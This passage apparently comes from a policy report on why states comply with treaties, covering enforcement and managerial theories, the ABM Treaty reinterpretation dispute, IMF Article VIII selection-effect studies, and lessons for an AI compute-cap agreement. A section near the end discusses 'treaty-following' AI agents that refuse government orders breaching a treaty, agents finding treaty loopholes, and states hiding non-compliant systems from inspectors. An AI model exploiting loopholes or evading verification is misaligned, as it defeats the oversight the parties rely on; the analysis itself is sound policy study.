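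In *Enforcing International Law*, Victor makes a related argument about environmental treaties in general. Negotiators have usually agreed on commitments first and left enforcement until later, relying on soft measures or none at all. He thinks the record that seems to justify this practice is misleading and no guide to a treaty on global warming.

### Stronger enforcement in trade and Europe

A treaty system that has become more demanding over time allows a better comparison. If the enforcement view is right, its penalties should have grown along with its duties, and Downs and colleagues find that this happened in world trade. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a panel's ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, completed in 1994, removed many of the worst remaining trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization (WTO).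 Panels now had deadlines, and their rulings took effect unless every member voted to reject them. If the losing government neither changed its policy nor offered compensation, the winner automatically got permission to retaliate. Downs and colleagues believe that the deeper cuts in trade barriers would have been impossible without these changes to enforcement.

They see the same pattern in Europe. When the member states agreed to closer integration in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they also gave the European Court of Justice more power to monitor and punish breaches.

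These histories fit the theory, but they do not show that stronger enforcement made deeper cooperation possible. Governments that had come to trust one another might have been more willing to accept both. The WTO's penalties also depended on the consent of its most powerful member. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear new appeals from December 2019. A government that lost a case could then stall the ruling by filing an appeal.

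Downs expected enforcement to matter more in environmental treaties in thirty years' time, once the field's young institutions had moved on to harder duties. The treaties may have developed in the opposite direction. According to Columbia SIPA's *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, environmental non-compliance procedures have become more sophisticated but also softer and more focused on help. An enforcement theorist could reply that the duties stayed shallow, though this would need separate evidence.

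### Breaches that look deliberate

Downs and colleagues also examined violations, where they expected selection to bias the evidence less. Even if states sign few mixed-motive treaties, those treaties should account for a large share of violations. One of their examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which several navies knowingly violated.

There were many more violations under GATT. The European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus fruit, and Canada restricted exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. Downs and colleagues grant that some rules were unclear, but they think pressure from domestic producers explains far more of the violations than ambiguity or lack of capacity does. GATT authorised sanctions only once, but enforcement was more common than that. Between 1974 and 1994, the United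 States unilaterally imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it brought.

Politicians may have wanted GATT's formal penalties to be weak. Downs suggests that they favoured free trade most of the time but knew that in a recession they might badly need to protect an industry. They therefore had reason to choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to make an occasional breach worthwhile. If this is right, GATT's penalties were mild because its members expected deliberate breaches, including their own.

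Members of eleven international fisheries commissions also often broke the rules, and many of the worst offenders were developed countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Each government saw little reason to restrain its own fishermen when others would take the fish. These cases show that self-interested breaches happen in important treaties, but not how common they are, because Downs and colleagues chose them as counterexamples and do not claim that they are typical.

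Downs adds that ambiguity and incapacity can result from choices. Negotiators may leave a rule vague because they could not agree on a clear one, and a government may later use the vagueness as cover. If ambiguity were usually innocent, states should be eager to clarify a rule once a dispute arises, and should find it fairly easy. Capacity depends partly on how much money and attention political leaders give to a treaty, which depends on what their voters want. Sending aid after every failure to comply could even encourage other states to fail. He does not deny that many states face real limits, so the managerial remedies may still work where a government wants to comply.

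### The oil tankers

Both schools cite the success of the 1978 rule that required new oil tankers to have separate ballast tanks as evidence for their view. Under the earlier limits on discharges, tankers had released three to thirty times the legal amount. For Chayes and Chayes, the new rule showed how better rules could make violations visible and almost end them. Downs and colleagues emphasize that a port could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the required certificate. One day in detention cost the operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than the usual fine for discharging oil.

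Mitchell, whose research both sides rely on, compared the two rules in *Regime design matters* (1994). Both applied to the same countries over the same period and gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat, so he attributes the difference in compliance to their design. The equipment rule made violations easier to see and carried credible sanctions. It also cost governments less to apply, because they could build on existing institutions, and it prevented most violations, because oil and ballast water no longer mixed.

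These features arrived together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. If ports had inspected the tanks but had no power to detain a ship, some owners would probably have saved money by not installing them. Ports that could detain ships but had no simple way to spot a violation would have had much the same trouble as before 1978. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) also stresses that leadership on the issue had passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the environment and had much more power over other states.

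The penalties in this case fell on shipowners. A port can detain a private ship at little risk to itself, but putting comparable pressure on a major power would be much more dangerous.

### A correlation across fifty agreements

Downs later reported a statistical test of fifty multilateral environmental agreements, which he and his colleagues took from a United Nations register. All were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five used vague phrases such as "appropriate action", and ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

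This strong association suggests that governments consider penalties relevant. But the depth score measured the change in behaviour between the signing of an agreement and recent reports on its impact, so it included any change that would have happened anyway. Downs and colleagues had warned against this in 1996. They dismissed the Montreal cuts as shallow, arguing that companies were ready to make them, but this later measure would count such cuts as depth.

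The score also measures what treaties achieved rather than what governments promised. The correlation could arise because governments demand penalties before they accept difficult duties, because penalties make treaties work better, or because governments that care about a problem both write stricter treaties and do more about it at home. The sample covers only one field, and only ten of its agreements had explicit penalties. Downs calls the measure crude and the data only a small first step. The best test would compare deep treaties that differ only in whether they have penalties, but he notes there are too few deep treaties without penalties.

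### The managerial replies

Managerialists doubt that sanctions would work even if demanding treaties needed them. *The New Sovereignty* argues that treaties rarely provide for sanctions, that states rarely use the power when they have it, and that sanctions would probably fail if they did. Repeated use burdens the state that imposes them, and usually only a great power can organise it. Sanctions therefore fall mostly on weak states and lose legitimacy as a result. Downs and colleagues largely accept that formal international sanctions are weak, but they think the most effective enforcement is often decentralised, with individual states threatening to retaliate or to withhold cooperation on another matter.

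This reply makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. For Downs, enforcement includes any threatened response that removes the gain from a breach, such as a cancelled loan, a halt to unrelated talks or damage to a state's reputation. Almost every treaty has some such threat behind it, so if a deep treaty with no written penalties holds, an enforcement theorist can point to an unwritten one. The managerial claim that exposure deters violations also becomes hard to distinguish from the enforcement view.

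Managerialists also warn that retaliation can hurt the states that kept the treaty and may set off a series of counter-retaliations over a minor breach. False alarms make this danger worse, and Downs agrees that a state may punish a violation that never happened and provoke a real one. He recommends requiring stronger evidence before imposing any penalty, and then making the penalty larger. But leaders who wait for evidence may be accused at home of ignoring a violation.

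Another objection is that the prospect of penalties keeps states from joining. Downs tested this on his fifty agreements. Fourteen had begun with wide membership, soft duties and weak enforcement, while seven had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others over time. The median agreement among the seven was 53 per cent deeper on his scale, and their membership had grown by an average of 308 per cent. That growth is less impressive than it looks, because a treaty that starts with a handful of members can easily quadruple its membership. He also cautions that starting small achieves little in security matters if the states left out are the ones that pose the problem. An AI agreement without the United States or China would have this weakness.

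### Deep treaties without penalties

The hardest cases for the enforcement view are three arms control treaties from the end of the Cold War, none of which provided for penalties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 brought large reductions in non-nuclear forces. START, in 1991, cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent.

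Downs and colleagues are inclined to accept these as deep treaties that seem to have needed little enforcement, and say they never denied that such treaties exist. But they question how deep the three were, because the cuts look large by comparison with the conduct of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when they wrote. They argue that no one would judge NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

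The dates weaken this argument. The Soviet government signed all three treaties before the country broke up in December 1991, and it signed the INF Treaty four years earlier. Soviet aims had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. But if whatever leaders come to want counts as what they would have done anyway, almost any treaty that states sign willingly can be called shallow, and no example could refute the theory.

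Unwritten penalties may also have played a part. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that fear of punishment for a dramatic breach helped some American and Soviet arms agreements hold without formal enforcement clauses. Either side could have answered cheating by building more weapons. But both had been able to threaten this for decades, so the threat does not explain why they agreed to deep cuts only in the late 1980s.

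Downs and colleagues believe that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They still recommend enforcement because policymakers can use it deliberately, whereas scholars know relatively little about how to change what another government wants.

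## The view that states obey rules they have absorbed

The American international lawyer Harold Koh argues that a government's aims can change as repeated dealings across borders gradually build international rules into the state's own law and politics. He calls this transnational legal process and describes it in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), a long essay reviewing *The New Sovereignty* and one other book.

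Koh distinguishes obedience from compliance, which he defines more narrowly than most scholars do. In his usage, a state complies when it follows a rule to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, and obeys when it has accepted the rule as its own. The two look the same from outside, but the difference should appear when the rewards and penalties change, because a state that was only complying would then stop.

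### Interaction, interpretation and internalisation

The process begins with an interaction, in which someone forces a dispute about a rule. The challenger can be another government, a campaign group, a company or a private person who goes to court. Campaigners usually need allies in office, such as a legislator or a senior official, to take up the rule inside the government.

The dispute then has to go to a body that can interpret the rule, such as a court, legislative committee, treaty body or government legal office. In the last step, internalisation, the winning side gets its interpretation into the state's domestic system. Koh calls this legal internalisation when legislators enact the interpretation, judges apply it or officials write it into their procedures. Internalisation can also be political, when leaders adopt the rule as policy, or social, when the public comes to see it as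 legitimate and generally follows it. Later disputes start from the interpretation that won, and over many rounds the state's view of its own interests may change.

Koh thinks that theories based on self-interest miss this because they take a state's interests as given. He is closer to the Chayeses, and agrees with them that argument does more than sanctions to bring about compliance. But he thinks they concentrate on argument between governments and do not fully explain why a government gives way to it. He argues that it gives way because people inside the state take up the outside argument and have the power to make the government act on it.

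### Conforming without being persuaded

The lawyers Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks think Koh left the psychology of this process vague. In *How to Influence States* (2004), they distinguish three ways of changing a state's conduct. Coercion changes what the state gains or loses by its conduct, while persuasion convinces people that a rule is right. In acculturation, a state copies the states around it because it wants to belong or fears seeming backward, and its officials may never consider whether the rule is good.

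A persuaded government should follow a rule even when nobody is watching. An acculturated one may adopt the outward form, such as a ministry or a statute, and do little with it. It may also change course when its peers do. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own within about a year. Some of this may have been acculturation, though each government also had practical reasons to want the expertise. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

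### The dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Koh's examples include the American dispute in the 1980s over the meaning of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Article V banned developing or testing missile defences based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in 1983.

In October 1985 his administration adopted a new reading of the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, relied on an agreed statement attached to it, which dealt separately with future systems based on "other physical principles". He concluded that Article V covered only the kinds of interceptor and radar that existed in 1972. State Department records show that this broad reading would have let the United States develop and test lasers, for example, even if they were not fixed on the ground.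 On the traditional reading, Article V also applied to new technology.

In a 1985 White House directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, Reagan called the broad reading of the treaty "fully justified" but kept the programme within the restrictive one. He acknowledged that this had made the research slower, more expensive and technically less certain.

The Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to go further and asked Reagan to restructure the programme immediately around the broad reading, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from early 1987, record his complaint that the existing limits were already doing harm. One experiment, Delta 181, was originally designed to intercept its target but was now "redesigned to miss". The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which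 argued for the broad reading, added that the restrictive one prevented realistic tests of space rockets.

At the same meeting, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Weinberger to make sure that the law allowed him to spend money on a restructured programme. He added that Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was going through the treaty's negotiating record himself. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 261* shows that Reagan ordered consultations with Congress and the allies before deciding.

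Nunn concluded that the traditional reading was correct. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported his charge that Sofaer had repeatedly misrepresented what officials and senators said when the Senate considered the treaty in 1972. Nunn had also warned Reagan that an abrupt change "would provoke a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer replied with a 300-page study in which he maintained that the treaty was ambiguous and that the Senate had been misled about its meaning.

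Congress decided the matter through its control of money and appointments. The Senate voted 58 to 38, largely on party lines, to ban spending on the expanded tests, according to the Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*. Republicans held up the defence bill, which required congressional approval for any reinterpretation. They gave way after Nunn threatened to block a Supreme Court nomination, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. Nunn also said that if the White House insisted on the reinterpretation, he would demand the whole negotiating record of the INF Treaty before supporting that treaty. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

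Each of Koh's steps appears in this case. The reinterpretation provoked the dispute, rival lawyers interpreted the text, and Congress wrote the result into law. The case is good evidence that people inside a state can hold its leaders to a treaty those leaders would rather loosen, even on a major weapons programme.

### Rules the other side never saw

The Pentagon's legal unit for missile-defence tests is also an example of internalisation. Its work became routine enough that the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) included an appendix on compliance with the treaty.

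But Chayes and Chayes note that no Soviet lawyer had seen or approved the unit's classified rules. A Soviet lawyer could not have worked out all the American criteria from the treaty either, because one set of rules separated prohibited strategic warheads from permitted tactical ones by features the treaty does not mention, such as speed and angle of re-entry.

The State Department favoured an alternative that would have set the same limits for both sides on laser power, the size of a laser's optics and interceptor speed, with no restrictions on tests below those limits. Weinberger did not want to haggle with the Soviets over such limits. They would also have been difficult to police. The State Department's published papers from the meeting include a preliminary assessment that the United States would have "very low confidence" of detecting Soviet tests of many such devices.

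Internal review could therefore reassure Congress much more easily than it could reassure Moscow, because Congress could question the officials who ran it. The problem remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. Later American and Russian agreements clarified which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed, but the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that each country still had to judge for itself whether systems with faster interceptors complied.

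### Obedience or self-interest

Reagan had practical reasons for his directive, though obedience may also have played a part, since he accepted delay and extra cost to stay within a reading that he thought he could lawfully abandon. In October 1985 advice that the State Department has published, the arms control adviser Paul Nitze wrote that the traditional reading left enough room for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress funded it fully. He added that the United States should preserve its case against the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Accusing the Soviet Union of a breach would have been harder if the United States had just loosened the treaty for itself.

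By 1987 the restrictions had become more burdensome, and Weinberger wanted to get rid of them. The administration held back largely because it feared losing money and votes in Congress. This looks a lot like enforcement, except that the penalty came from within the state. It is not certain that the senators had absorbed the treaty as a norm, because they were also defending the Senate's role in making treaties, and Weinberger thought Nunn was acting like a presidential candidate.

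Koh can reply that a rule does not need to convince everyone. If it gives legislators a reason to resist the president, it has changed what the state does, whatever the legislators' private motives. This defence is fair, but it makes internalisation harder to distinguish from an ordinary domestic struggle over interests. Clearer evidence would be a state that kept a burdensome rule when neither foreigners nor domestic opponents could punish a breach. Such cases are hard to find, because breaches that nobody could punish would often go undiscovered.

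### Time and closed governments

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was thirteen years old when the dispute began, and successive administrations had applied the traditional reading. Internalisation can take much longer. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951 but did not pass the Human Rights Act, which lets British courts enforce the convention's rights, until 1998. Koh gives no timetable, so it is hard to say when a rule has had long enough to be internalised, and an AI agreement might face its first serious test within months.

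Absorbed rules can also disappear quickly. Congress stopped Reagan from reinterpreting the treaty but did not stop George W. Bush from leaving it. Thirty-two members of the House sued to prevent the withdrawal, but a federal judge dismissed their case in December 2002.

Closed governments are a harder test, because Koh's process relies on people who can challenge their leaders, and no Soviet legislator could have done what Nunn did. Chayes and Chayes believe that the internal bargaining behind Soviet arms control positions was more compartmentalised than the American kind but not fundamentally different. But the studies they rely on mostly cover negotiations, and officials who can argue over a proposal in private may still be unable to stop a violation.

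In *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that outside ideas influenced Soviet policy. Soviet scientists who worked with Western colleagues on arms control had few ways to reach decision-makers, but once they had persuaded the top leader, he could put their advice into effect with little opposition. Whether a closed state absorbs a rule may therefore depend heavily on one person, and a successor could abandon the rule just as easily.

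Open governments do not always obey either. The Chayeses doubt that democracies are clearly more law-abiding, and cite a 1972 case in which an American court accepted that Congress could override a treaty. Congress had deliberately broken UN sanctions by allowing imports from white-ruled Rhodesia. In 1987, it defended a different international commitment.

### Who could carry an AI agreement into domestic practice

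The most obvious way for states to absorb the rules of an AI agreement is through national law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The Act requires these developers to report and manage risks rather than capping the computation they use, but officials and companies that already count computation for one law could do so for a treaty.

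Regulators could also develop a stake in the rules they apply. In China, providers of many public AI services must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. An agreement could use this existing bureaucracy. Its officials might stop a company from exceeding a cap, but they answer to the same party leadership that would decide whether to break the agreement, so they could hardly stop a secret state project.

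Compliance staff at AI companies could check planned training runs much as the Pentagon's lawyers checked missile tests. They would see a violation early, but their managers could overrule them. Company commitments can also change with the market or the political climate. Google promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in 2025. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make staff less dependent on their managers, and in 2025 California gave employees of large AI developers some protection of this kind.

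Professional norms can form faster than most law. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. But the norm did not bind scientists who worked in secret, such as those in the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was expanding in the same years. For a similar norm to form in AI, researchers would have to agree that large training runs are dangerous, and many do not.

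### AI agents built to follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes putting the rules into AI agents themselves, meaning systems that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they required an action that breached a designated treaty. For example, if a ministry told the agent to organise a training run above an agreed cap, it should refuse.

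Making states more willing to trust one another is difficult, and the article suggests that it may be easier to improve their ability to make credible promises. Monitoring how a rival uses its AI could expose military secrets, and AI agents might find loopholes in a treaty, whether or not they were ordered to. States that lead in AI might also promise to share its benefits and later stop sharing them. If each government's agents were built to keep the treaty, the other parties would have less need to monitor every use. The idea builds on the way some companies already train models to follow a written "constitution" or specification.

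The agents would apply a text all the parties had agreed to, whereas the Pentagon's unit applied secret rules it had written for itself. But the parties would still have to interpret that text. The article considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's general rules of interpretation, or giving a treaty its own rules and a body to settle disputes. The first option may not be enough, since Nunn and Sofaer read the same treaty and reached opposite conclusions. An agent trained by one government might also learn to favour that government's reading.

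It would be even harder to prove which agent a state was using. A government could show inspectors a system that follows the treaty and run a different one on a classified network, or retrain the first system after they left. Officials could also give the forbidden task to people. The method would be most reliable if a government depended on its agents so heavily that replacing them would be slow and easy to notice.

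The article accepts that technical problems remain and that states would have to settle who is responsible when an agent breaks the treaty. It recommends attributing the agent's acts to the state that deployed it. It leaves aside agents deployed by private actors, a large omission for a compute cap that would apply mainly to companies.

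## Whether high compliance shows that treaties change behaviour

A state may keep a treaty because it fears a penalty or has absorbed the rule, but it might also have behaved the same way without the treaty. Downs and colleagues used the example of school orchestras to show how this can happen when states write easy treaties. It can also happen with a demanding treaty if the states that join already wanted to do what it requires.

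### A treaty that changes nothing

Suppose that 100 states could join a treaty that changes nobody's conduct, and 60 of them would follow its rule anyway. Of those 60, 55 join. Of the other 40, only 5 join, perhaps to please an ally.

| | Would follow the rule anyway | Would not | Total | Share that follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 55 | 5 | 60 | 92% |
| **Non-members** | 5 | 35 | 40 | 12.5% |

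A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the treaty raised compliance by 79 percentage points, although its true effect is zero, an error called the selection effect.

The comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, points out that states outside a treaty may adopt its norms too. This narrows the gap between them and the treaty's members.

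Medical researchers avoid selection bias by deciding at random which patients get a drug. Nobody can assign treaties to states at random, so political scientists have tried to correct for it with statistics.

### Currency restrictions and the IMF

Their best-known dispute is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement. A state that accepts this article promises, among other things, not to restrict current payments to foreigners, such as a company's payments for imports. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to break the promise. The case is useful because the IMF does not directly reward states for accepting the article or punish them for staying out, so any effect should come from the promise itself.

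The political scientist Beth Simmons studied up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997, with one observation per country per year. States that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of these observations, and the others did so in 76 per cent. In an article published in 2000, she allowed for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and use of IMF loans, and still found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Her explanation was that signing raises expectations in financial markets, and that a government damages its reputation if it then disappoints them.

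*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) uses the same data to argue that most of the change came before states signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. States in those last four years behaved much like states that had already signed. This fits IMF practice, since officials usually encouraged a member to remove its restrictions before urging it to sign.

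Von Stein doubts that these governments changed early to have a good record when they signed, because signatories became somewhat more likely to impose restrictions again after the year of signing. States that eventually signed had also restricted payments less than states that never signed, even many years beforehand.

She suspected that governments committed to open markets were both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. No dataset measures that commitment, so she used a selection model, which is meant to account for unmeasured factors. One equation predicts which states will sign, and two others predict which signatories and which non-signatories will restrict payments. If states that sign despite measured traits that predict they won't also restrict payments less than those traits predict, something unmeasured is probably behind both. The model estimates the correlation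 between the two kinds of prediction error and adjusts the estimate of the treaty's effect for it.

For signatories, von Stein found a correlation of −0.53, which means that the hidden factors that led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After correcting for these factors, she found that signing reduced the chance of a restriction by 13 percentage points in a state's first year without restrictions and had almost no effect later. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that are not serious, because preparing to sign takes enough effort and political capital to deter them.

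### The reply from Simmons and Hopkins

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign sincerely, then face a crisis it did not foresee and refrain from imposing restrictions because it promised not to. They also count reforms made before signing as a possible effect of the treaty, since a government that intends to sign has reason to make sure it can comply.

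They then tested how much of the fall from 27 points to 13 was due to selection. Without any correction for hidden factors, von Stein's model gave an estimated effect of 16.4 points one year after a state's last restriction, compared with 12.9 points with the correction. Most of the difference from the 2000 article therefore came from other choices, chiefly how each model allowed for the time since the last restriction. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model marked the years after a state had signed. This variable predicted almost perfectly that the state was a signatory, which makes the method's estimates unreliable.

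Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar state that did not sign. They divided the data into six-year periods, and in 66 of these a state signed in the fifth year. They looked for partners among 1,634 periods in which no state signed, and required each pair to have restricted payments equally often in the first four years. The pairs also had to be broadly similar in other respects, including openness to foreign capital and membership of GATT, which they used as signs of a government's will to open its economy. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

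In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their partners. This is close to the original estimate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the result is also compatible with von Stein's estimate of 13 points.

The matched signatories were also unusual, because in one of the matched samples 66 per cent of them still had restrictions the year before they signed, whereas most future signatories had removed theirs by then. The IMF generally did not let a state sign while it kept restrictions, so many of the matched signatories probably had to lift theirs to sign. If so, part of the 24 points reflects a condition of entry, which is still an effect of the treaty but a different one from restraining a government years after it signs.

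### What the two methods assume

Matching works only if researchers have measured everything important that affects both joining and complying. Suppose that 50 of the 100 states in the earlier example are rich, and that 40 of these would follow the rule anyway. Of those 40, 37 join, as do 2 of the other 10. A researcher who compares rich states only with each other will find that 95 per cent of members follow the rule and 27 per cent of non-members do. The treaty still seems to raise compliance by 68 percentage points, although it has no effect, because the rich states that were already willing to follow the rule were more likely to join.

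Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching assumes there is no hidden selection. They think it at least narrows down what the hidden factor could be, and gives scholars pairs of real countries to study in detail. But matching can fail even in better conditions. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) describes an American experiment on whether telephone calls persuade people to vote. Researchers matched people on the call list who had not been called with people who were never on the list. Turnout should have been the same, since neither group had received a call, but it differed by 5.6 percentage points.

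Selection models allow for hidden factors, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Von Stein assumed that the unmeasured influences on signing and on restrictions followed a particular bell-shaped joint distribution. Such a model also needs at least one variable that affects whether a state signs but does not directly affect whether it restricts payments. Simmons and Hopkins object that von Stein gave no theoretical reason to think her variables met this condition.

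Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the Article VIII data with a model that allows many other distributions. They found that, on average, signing made signatories 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, and that the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade. They estimated that signing would have made non-signatories 10.5 points less likely to restrict payments. They read this difference as evidence of screening, because the states that stayed out would have had to change more.

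The model used by Braumoeller and colleagues still depends on assumptions, for example that the practice of neighbouring countries affects a state's restrictions only by making it more likely to sign. A government might easily copy its neighbours' currency policy without signing anything. Their results also conflict with von Stein's. She found that the hidden factors that led signatories to join made them less likely to restrict payments, while Braumoeller and colleagues found that they made restrictions more likely. Since two reasonable models of much the same data give opposite directions for this hidden influence, neither has removed the problem of selection.

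| Analysis | How it handles selection | Estimated reduction in the chance of a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Not at all | 50 points |
| Simmons's 2000 article | Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Selection model | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | More flexible model of hidden factors | About 6 points on average, lasting a decade |

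These estimates do not all measure the same thing, but every analysis found that signing made some difference, at least at first. Signing probably did restrain governments a little, but it had much less effect than the simple comparison suggests.

### Reviews of many treaties

One article of one treaty is a narrow basis for conclusions about treaties in general. The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched for every quantitative study of what treaties achieve and found 224. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

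Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues or security. Article VIII is therefore in the field where treaties have worked best, and even there the more cautious estimates of effect are small.

The review also bears on the dispute between the managerial and enforcement views. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. The researchers had said in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on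 health and its social determinants*, that they would compare treaties by policy field and by enforcement mechanism, so they did not choose these comparisons after seeing the data.

This supports the enforcement view, but less strongly than it appears to. Combining studies does not remove any selection bias they contain. Governments also choose which treaties get penalties, so the result raises the same doubts as the correlation of 0.74 that Downs reported. They may choose transparency and help for a treaty whose members lack money or skill precisely because good results are hard to achieve.

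The lack of a significant effect in five fields does not show that those treaties failed. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers may have studied many of them too little to detect a benefit. To combine different outcomes, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect can produce a large Z-statistic if the dataset is big enough. Studies of trade often use thousands of pairs of countries, whereas a study of a security treaty may have only a few cases. Some of the difference between fields may therefore reflect the amount of data.

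In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman writes that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signing, and studies of entry into force found none. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by spreading norms during negotiation rather than through law. That would support Koh's emphasis on interaction more than his emphasis on domestic legislation. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties when they were already changing course, as the IMF's members did.

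Hoffman concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. The evidence is too indirect to support such a firm rule, but it puts the burden on managerialists to show that transparency and help are enough for a treaty with demanding duties.

### What this can tell the drafters of an AI agreement

A compute cap between the United States and China would be very different from the agreements in these studies. Article VIII had more than a hundred potential members, and a currency restriction does limited damage and can be reversed. The review by Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT agreements, which are probably the nearest precedents for a bargain between two rivals.

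An average effect is also of limited use when an agreement depends on one or two states complying. On the smallest estimates that Simmons and Hopkins discuss, signing cut from 24 to 11 per cent the chance that a state would reimpose restrictions a year after lifting them. That is a good result for a currency rule, but in an AI agreement, an 11 per cent chance that a major power would secretly exceed the cap might be enough to make its rival break the cap first.

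Researchers also could not easily measure the effect of such an agreement after it was signed. If both leading powers joined, researchers would have no comparable state outside the agreement from which to infer what the two would otherwise have done. They would need evidence from inside each government, for example that officials had cancelled a planned training run because of the cap.

### What joining reveals

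Selection makes it harder for researchers to tell what a treaty caused, but it can help a government judge what a rival intends. In the example of 100 states, an observer who knew nothing about a particular state would put the chance that it was willing to follow the rule at 60 per cent. Learning that the state had joined should raise that estimate to 92 per cent, even though the treaty does not change any state's behaviour.

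Membership is good evidence that a state is willing to comply only if unwilling states mostly stay out. If 35 of the 40 unwilling states joined, only 61 per cent of members would be willing, and membership would be almost no evidence of willingness. Something similar may have happened with human rights treaties. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign them for diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for violating them.

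Simmons explains that a burden governments must accept before joining a treaty can separate sincere governments from opportunists, who have less reason to accept it. She cites the political scientist Lisa Martin, who found that American presidents usually choose treaties over executive agreements for the most valuable commitments. Martin argues that the difficulty of getting a treaty ratified reassures other countries. Beijing would learn a good deal about American intentions if two-thirds of the Senate voted for a compute cap, but Washington would learn less about Chinese intentions from approval by China's legislature, which the Communist Party controls.

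Screening out states that intend to cheat would be harder for an AI agreement than for Article VIII, because a cheat could gain a great deal by joining and getting its rival to slow down. How much harder depends on how quickly the rival detects the cheating. In the ten-round compute-cap game, a state that always complied got 30, and one that cheated from the start got 24 if its rival found out after two rounds. Two states that race without an agreement would get 20 each, so joining is worth 10 to a state that intends to comply but only 4 to one that intends to cheat. An entry requirement that lowered a state's payoff by 6 would therefore deter only the cheat from joining.

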